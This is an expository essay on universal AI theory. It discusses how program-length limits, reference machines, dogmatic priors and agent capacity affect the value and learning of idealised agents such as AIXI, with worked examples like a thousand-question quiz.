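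In that 2025 paper, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor use the construction to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition for players who know the repeated game but not each other's strategies. Such players end up showing heads and tails about equally often in matching pennies if the discount is close to 0, meaning that the current round matters far more than later ones. Players who don't know the game can use Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current weight and follows that environment's best policy for a while. The probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response then approaches 1, and the players' strategies are limit-computable.

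The result depends on randomness. John Nachbar had proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition. The result also depends on all the players using the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people, though perhaps less so for people who share a culture.

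*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts the agent itself in the class. The class includes all computable universes, and each agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Reflective oracles again keep the agents' predictions of each other consistent. Since simpler universes get more weight, an agent expects others to resemble it. If its program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. With the payoffs used earlier, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

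## What a larger length limit buys

Let $v(l)$ be the value of the best program of at most $l$ bits. It never falls as $l$ grows, because every program that fits within one limit also fits within any higher one. When agent and environment are separate and later rewards are discounted, $v(l)$ approaches the value of the unlimited ideal, since for any ε > 0 some finite program comes within ε of it. Under the universal mixture, that ideal is AIXI, and $v(l)$ never reaches its value because no finite program does.

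Raising a limit of "at most $l$ bits" can't lower the best value, because the shorter options are still allowed. Orseau's plainer version uses a memory block of exactly $l$ bits, so a larger block can be worse. In the earlier world where live cells are useful but every cell subtracts 0.01 from the value, the best start has six cells and a value of about 0.92. A limit of ten cells still allows that start, but a block of exactly ten cells has a value of at most 0.90.

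How quickly does $v(l)$ approach the ideal? Under the universal mixture, the earlier program that stores the best value rounded down gives a bound. Each extra bit of the stored number halves the possible loss. If the rest of the program takes $c$ bits, and $V^*$ is AIXI's value, then for any $l$ above $c$, roughly

$$V^* - v(l) \le 2^{-(l-c)}$$

If $c$ were 2,000, the best program within a limit of 2,007 bits would fall short of the optimal value by less than 0.01, and the best within 2,020 bits by about a millionth. So once the limit leaves room for the fixed code, raising it further would gain almost nothing. Such programs exist, but Leike and Hutter proved that finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable.

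A longer program can contain more knowledge, but the fixed code already includes a description of the designer's beliefs. That description is short for the universal mixture because the mixture contains no knowledge of any particular world. Orseau and Ring prefer a mixture biased by what people know. If that knowledge takes a billion bits to write down, the bound doesn't help until $l$ exceeds a billion, and the value of extra bits below that length depends on the environment.

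In the embedded model, $v(l)$ still never falls as $l$ grows, but it may not approach the best possible value. In the earlier example where utility is nonzero only when infinitely many cells are live, $v(l)$ stays at 0.

### A quiz with a thousand questions

A hypothetical quiz shows how much stored answers can raise a program's score. It has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, asked once each in a fixed order, and the score is the fraction answered correctly. The designer knows all the answers, but they have no pattern, so no short program can produce them. A program with 400 bits of stored answers, plus the code to read them, gets those 400 questions right and guesses the other 600. It gets 300 of those right on average, for an average score of 0.7. Each stored answer adds 0.0005 to the average score.

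The program can make better use of 400 bits, though. For a group of three questions, it can use one bit to store the answer that at least two of them share, and give that answer to all three. All three answers agree in a quarter of such groups and exactly two agree in the rest, so the program averages 2.25 right answers for one bit. Storing one answer and guessing the other two would average only 2.

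| What the 400 bits contain | Average score |
|---|---|
| 400 separate answers | 0.70 |
| 100 separate answers and 300 majorities | 0.775 |
| The number of the best of $2^{400}$ random-looking lists of answers | about 0.85 |

For the last row, a short program expands each 400-bit number into a list of 1,000 answers, and the designer picks the number whose list best matches the truth. Nobody could carry out that search, but the program exists, and no other way of using 400 bits does noticeably better on a typical set of answers. Under the best coding, the first 400 bits raise the score by about 0.35 and the remaining 600 by only 0.15.

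Now suppose the quiz repeats all 1,000 questions a hundred times and reveals the right answer after each question. A short program that starts with no stored answers can record each revealed answer. It makes about 500 mistakes in the first round and none after that, for a score of 0.995. A program that starts with 400 answers makes about 300 mistakes and scores 0.997. The stored answers prevent about 200 mistakes no matter how long the quiz goes on, so the gap in scores shrinks as rounds are added. Over a thousand rounds, the scores are 0.9995 and 0.9997.

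This depends on the agent being patient. With a discount of 0.9, the repeats come far too late to matter, so the short program scores about 0.5. A program that stores the first 44 answers scores about 0.995.

An agent can therefore learn some things for itself, but the designer has to build in whatever it needs before it has had a chance to learn. This includes any knowledge it needs to avoid a permanent first mistake. In Hutter's example of the two doors, one stored bit identifies the right door and raises the expected value from a half to nearly the maximum, the same gain as from storing all 1,000 answers in the quiz. Hibbard's more practical example is that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, because agents that start out knowing a lot about our environment do better in it. But Google's car system would do worse than universal AI in environments unrelated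 to driving.

### Stored results and computing time

A program can also store results that it could have computed. This never raises $v(l)$ in the standard setting, where computing takes no time, but it can in Orseau and Ring's model, where the environment keeps running while the agent computes.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) analyses this exchange for tasks where a checker can tell whether a proposed solution is right. An agent with a checker can always succeed by trying every possible solution. Levin and Solomonoff's universal search takes at most about $2^n$ times as long as the best solver for the task, where $n$ is that solver's length in bits. For a 30-bit solver, this is a factor of about a billion. If stored experience shortens the solution's description by ten bits, for instance by letting it reuse a named routine, the search becomes 1,024 times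 faster.

In general, the logarithm of the speed-up equals the number of bits by which the stored data shorten the solution's description. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this follows by simple algebra once search time is defined the right way. Similarly, each known bit halves the number of tests in Sunehag's string search. Achille and Soatto also show that learning from the past can speed up the search by a factor of at most $2^k$ if a source with a $k$-bit description generates both the past tasks and the new one. Storing ever more experience from a simple source therefore eventually brings little further speed-up.

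They also conclude that agents with unlimited time have no need to learn. A chess program, for example, could find the best move by searching every continuation. They call systems that succeed this way "savants". The conclusion seems right as long as there is a checker, but it doesn't apply to the quiz. If nobody reveals whether an answer is right until it's too late to change it, no amount of computing can replace a stored fact.

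But one of their models is close to the quiz. It has infinitely many yes-or-no facts with random values, and some appear in the data far more often than others. The frequency of the $k$-th most common fact is proportional to $k^{-1/\beta}$, and for human language they take $\beta$ to be about 0.8. Suppose quiz questions come up with these frequencies, and a program stores the most common answers and guesses the rest. With 400 answers it scores about 0.90. Halving its errors, to reach 0.95, takes 6,400 answers, and halving them again takes more than 100,000. Achille and Soatto's formula for search time has the same exponent, so the shortfall in the logarithm of the speed-up also halves only when memory grows sixteenfold.

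### A length in bits depends on the machine

All of these numbers assume a fixed reference machine. Suppose a second machine can run the first one's programs with the help of a $c$-bit interpreter. Then, for a fixed environment,

$$v_2(l + c) \ge v_1(l)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the best values under a limit on the two machines. For theorems about ever longer programs, a constant like $c$ hardly matters. But if $l$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 5,000, the inequality gives no information about what 1,000 bits can do on the second machine.

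The length limit needed for a given score can differ by any amount between machines. We can modify a machine so that the single bit 0 runs a program containing all 1,000 quiz answers, while a 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. A one-bit limit is then enough for a perfect score, and every other program is only one bit longer than before. We can also build a machine that ignores all programs of 1,000 bits or fewer. A length limit therefore restricts only what the designer adds to what the machine already contains.

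Orseau and Ring's embedded model partly avoids this problem, because the world's rules determine what the $l$ bits do. If the world already contains a library that the agent can read, a short first program can achieve more. But a designer who doesn't know the world still has to choose $\rho$, and if $\rho$ is a universal mixture, its weights depend on a reference machine too.

### Machines that favour one policy

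The effect on the weights can be much worse than a shift in program lengths, as with the machines in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that favour any chosen computable policy $\pi$. The construction adds to an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent deviates from $\pi$, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

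This mixture still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is universal. Leike and Hutter call its weights a dogmatic prior.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and $\pi$ is the policy of doing nothing. While the agent does nothing, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, which stay at about 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose also that doing nothing has an expected value of 0.05 under $\xi$, and therefore under $\xi'$. If the agent does anything else, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is below 0.01. The optimal agent therefore does nothing, and it has no reason to test the threat unless the expected value of doing nothing falls to about 0.01.

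A smaller ε makes the agent stick to $\pi$ for longer. If ε is small enough, the agent follows $\pi$ for the first 44 steps, or however many carry nearly all the discount weight, so $\pi$ scores as close to the maximum as one wants. On a machine like this, $v(l)$ is almost flat, because a program that does nothing takes very few bits and raising the limit beyond that length adds hardly any value.

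These agents can fail at easy tasks. With an unsuitable machine, AIXI may predict only every third bit of a stream correctly, which is worse than guessing at random, or stay forever with a slot machine that pays poorly. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI predicts sequences successfully if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishment then can't deter it. Restricting the class of environments doesn't remove the problem in general. The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives each environment a copy that punishes deviations and puts most of the weight on the copies. It works even for classes that don't contain their own mixture. A decade after the original result, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

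Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property for any reference machine, but every other policy has it too. Given a policy and any rival, there is a computable environment in which both reach a point where they act differently. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent took the policy's action and 0 forever if it took the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

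### Possible remedies

An obvious remedy is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This excludes the earlier machine on which every policy is optimal for a lifetime of $m$ steps, since it needs $m$ extra bits to run an ordinary program. But it doesn't exclude dogmatic machines. With an ε of 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary program. The interpreter that runs a dogmatic machine's programs on the standard machine has to include a description of the favoured policy, but this is very short if the policy is to do nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to settle this by weighting every machine according to how easily others simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution.

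Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a symmetry condition. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give each environment a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. On their machines, each program begins with a keyword that determines whether the signs are normal or reversed, so an environment and its mirror image always have the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards, such as one that does nothing, loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original environment, so its total score is exactly 0.

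This rules out the most absurd cases, and any reference machine can be adapted in this way. But the choice of machine can still cause problems. A symmetric machine could put nearly all its weight on an environment that rewards pressing the left button and punishes pressing the right one, and on that environment's mirror image. The policy "press left until punished, then press right" would then score close to the maximum, although it learns only one bit. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine may be useful. For example, to measure an agent's intelligence at chess, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

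Another approach is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which leaves an agent too little time to explore before it has to start collecting rewards, so its initial bias never goes away. Lattimore's BayesExp explores more, and its average shortfall tends to zero for any reference machine, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Even with these remedies, a designer choosing a first program still needs good reasons for the weights in $\rho$.

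### A limit at the start and a limit for life

The final definition that Orseau and Ring give limits only the first program, while their self-rewriting agent has a memory limit throughout its life. In the repeated quiz, a short first program that may grow can collect all 1,000 answers, and its average score approaches 1. An agent that never has room for more than 400 separate answers still scores 0.7 in the hundredth round.

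*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a larger lasting capacity helps. It defines capacity as the amount of information about the past, $c$, that an agent's memory may contain, and considers the lowest long-run prediction error possible with that capacity. It calls an environment $k$-complex if this error is proportional to $1/c^k$. In a 1-complex environment, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error, however large the agent already is. But in the usual test environments, a large agent's error soon becomes so small that more capacity makes little difference. The quiz with very unequal frequencies is closer to the 1-complex environment. With $\beta$ at 0.8, storing the most common answers makes the error fall as $1/c^{0.25}$.

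Kumar and colleagues want environments in which an agent of limited capacity should never stop learning. They split the agent's error into two parts, one from discarding information and the other from failing to take in new information. They point out that constant learning isn't useful when everything in the past is equally informative about the future, because replacing an old item with a new one gains nothing. The repeated quiz is like this when all questions are equally common, so an agent with room for 400 answers can keep the first 400 it sees. If the quiz instead has ten groups of 100 questions and stays with each group for months, an agent with room for 100 answers can get an almost perfect score, but only if it keeps overwriting old answers. An agent that stops learning after the first group averages about 0.55.

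The December 2025 paper by Lewandowski and colleagues sets no explicit capacity. Its agents are limited only by being finite parts of a world that can carry out any computation. Such an agent can't produce every possible behaviour, because without new input it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. The environment also serves as the reference machine for measuring description lengths, so there is no need to pick one arbitrarily.

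Instead of reward, these agents maximise "interactivity". Let $K(\text{future})$ be the description length of the agent's inputs and outputs over the next $T$ steps, and $K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$ the description length for someone who already has the record of its past. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

An agent that always outputs 0 has near-zero interactivity because both terms are small. So does one that outputs coin tosses, because the past doesn't help to describe the future. Interactivity is high only when behaviour is complex but predictable from the past.

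By the paper's theorem, an agent's maximum interactivity grows in proportion to its capacity $C$. The maximum lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, give or take a fixed number of bits, where $\alpha$ is some constant fraction below 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, an agent with a capacity of 10,000 bits would have a maximum interactivity between about 1,000 and 10,000 bits. The proof of the lower bound uses an agent that spends part of its capacity simulating a smaller agent and the rest storing recent history, then searches through possible futures for the one with the highest interactivity. The proof of the upper bound assumes that $C$ bits are enough to describe any behaviour the agent generates. This is reasonable for an agent that sees only its own outputs. But behaviour includes inputs, and an environment that kept repeating a complicated pattern could supply far more than $C$ bits of predictable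 complexity.

Unlike $v(l)$, which can't exceed 1 and so has to level off, interactivity has no upper limit, and extra capacity is always useful. This follows more from the objective than from the agent being embedded. Interactivity is also a questionable measure of learning, because an agent that stores 500 random bits and replays them repeatedly has an interactivity of about 500 but never adapts to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as a speculative thesis. They do prove that an agent loses interactivity if it stops learning, but for finite-state agents they count every change of internal state as learning, including moving to the next item in a stored list.

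Description lengths are uncomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. At each step, the agent outputs an action of 1,000 numbers and observes only its previous action. A linear predictor forecasts its future actions. The agent simulates its next ten actions and compares the errors of two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. It then adjusts its policy to increase the difference, which favours actions that are hard to predict at first but possible to learn.

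With a deep linear network as its policy, the agent sustained its interactivity, and its actions formed a slowly changing wave. Widening the network helped slightly, and adding layers, up to four, helped a lot. With a similar network that used ReLU units, which turn negative values into zeros, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Extra capacity therefore helped only when the agent could train with it. Part of the ReLU networks' failure may come from the training method, which has to pass corrections back through ten simulated steps of up to four layers each, equivalent to a network of up to 40 layers.
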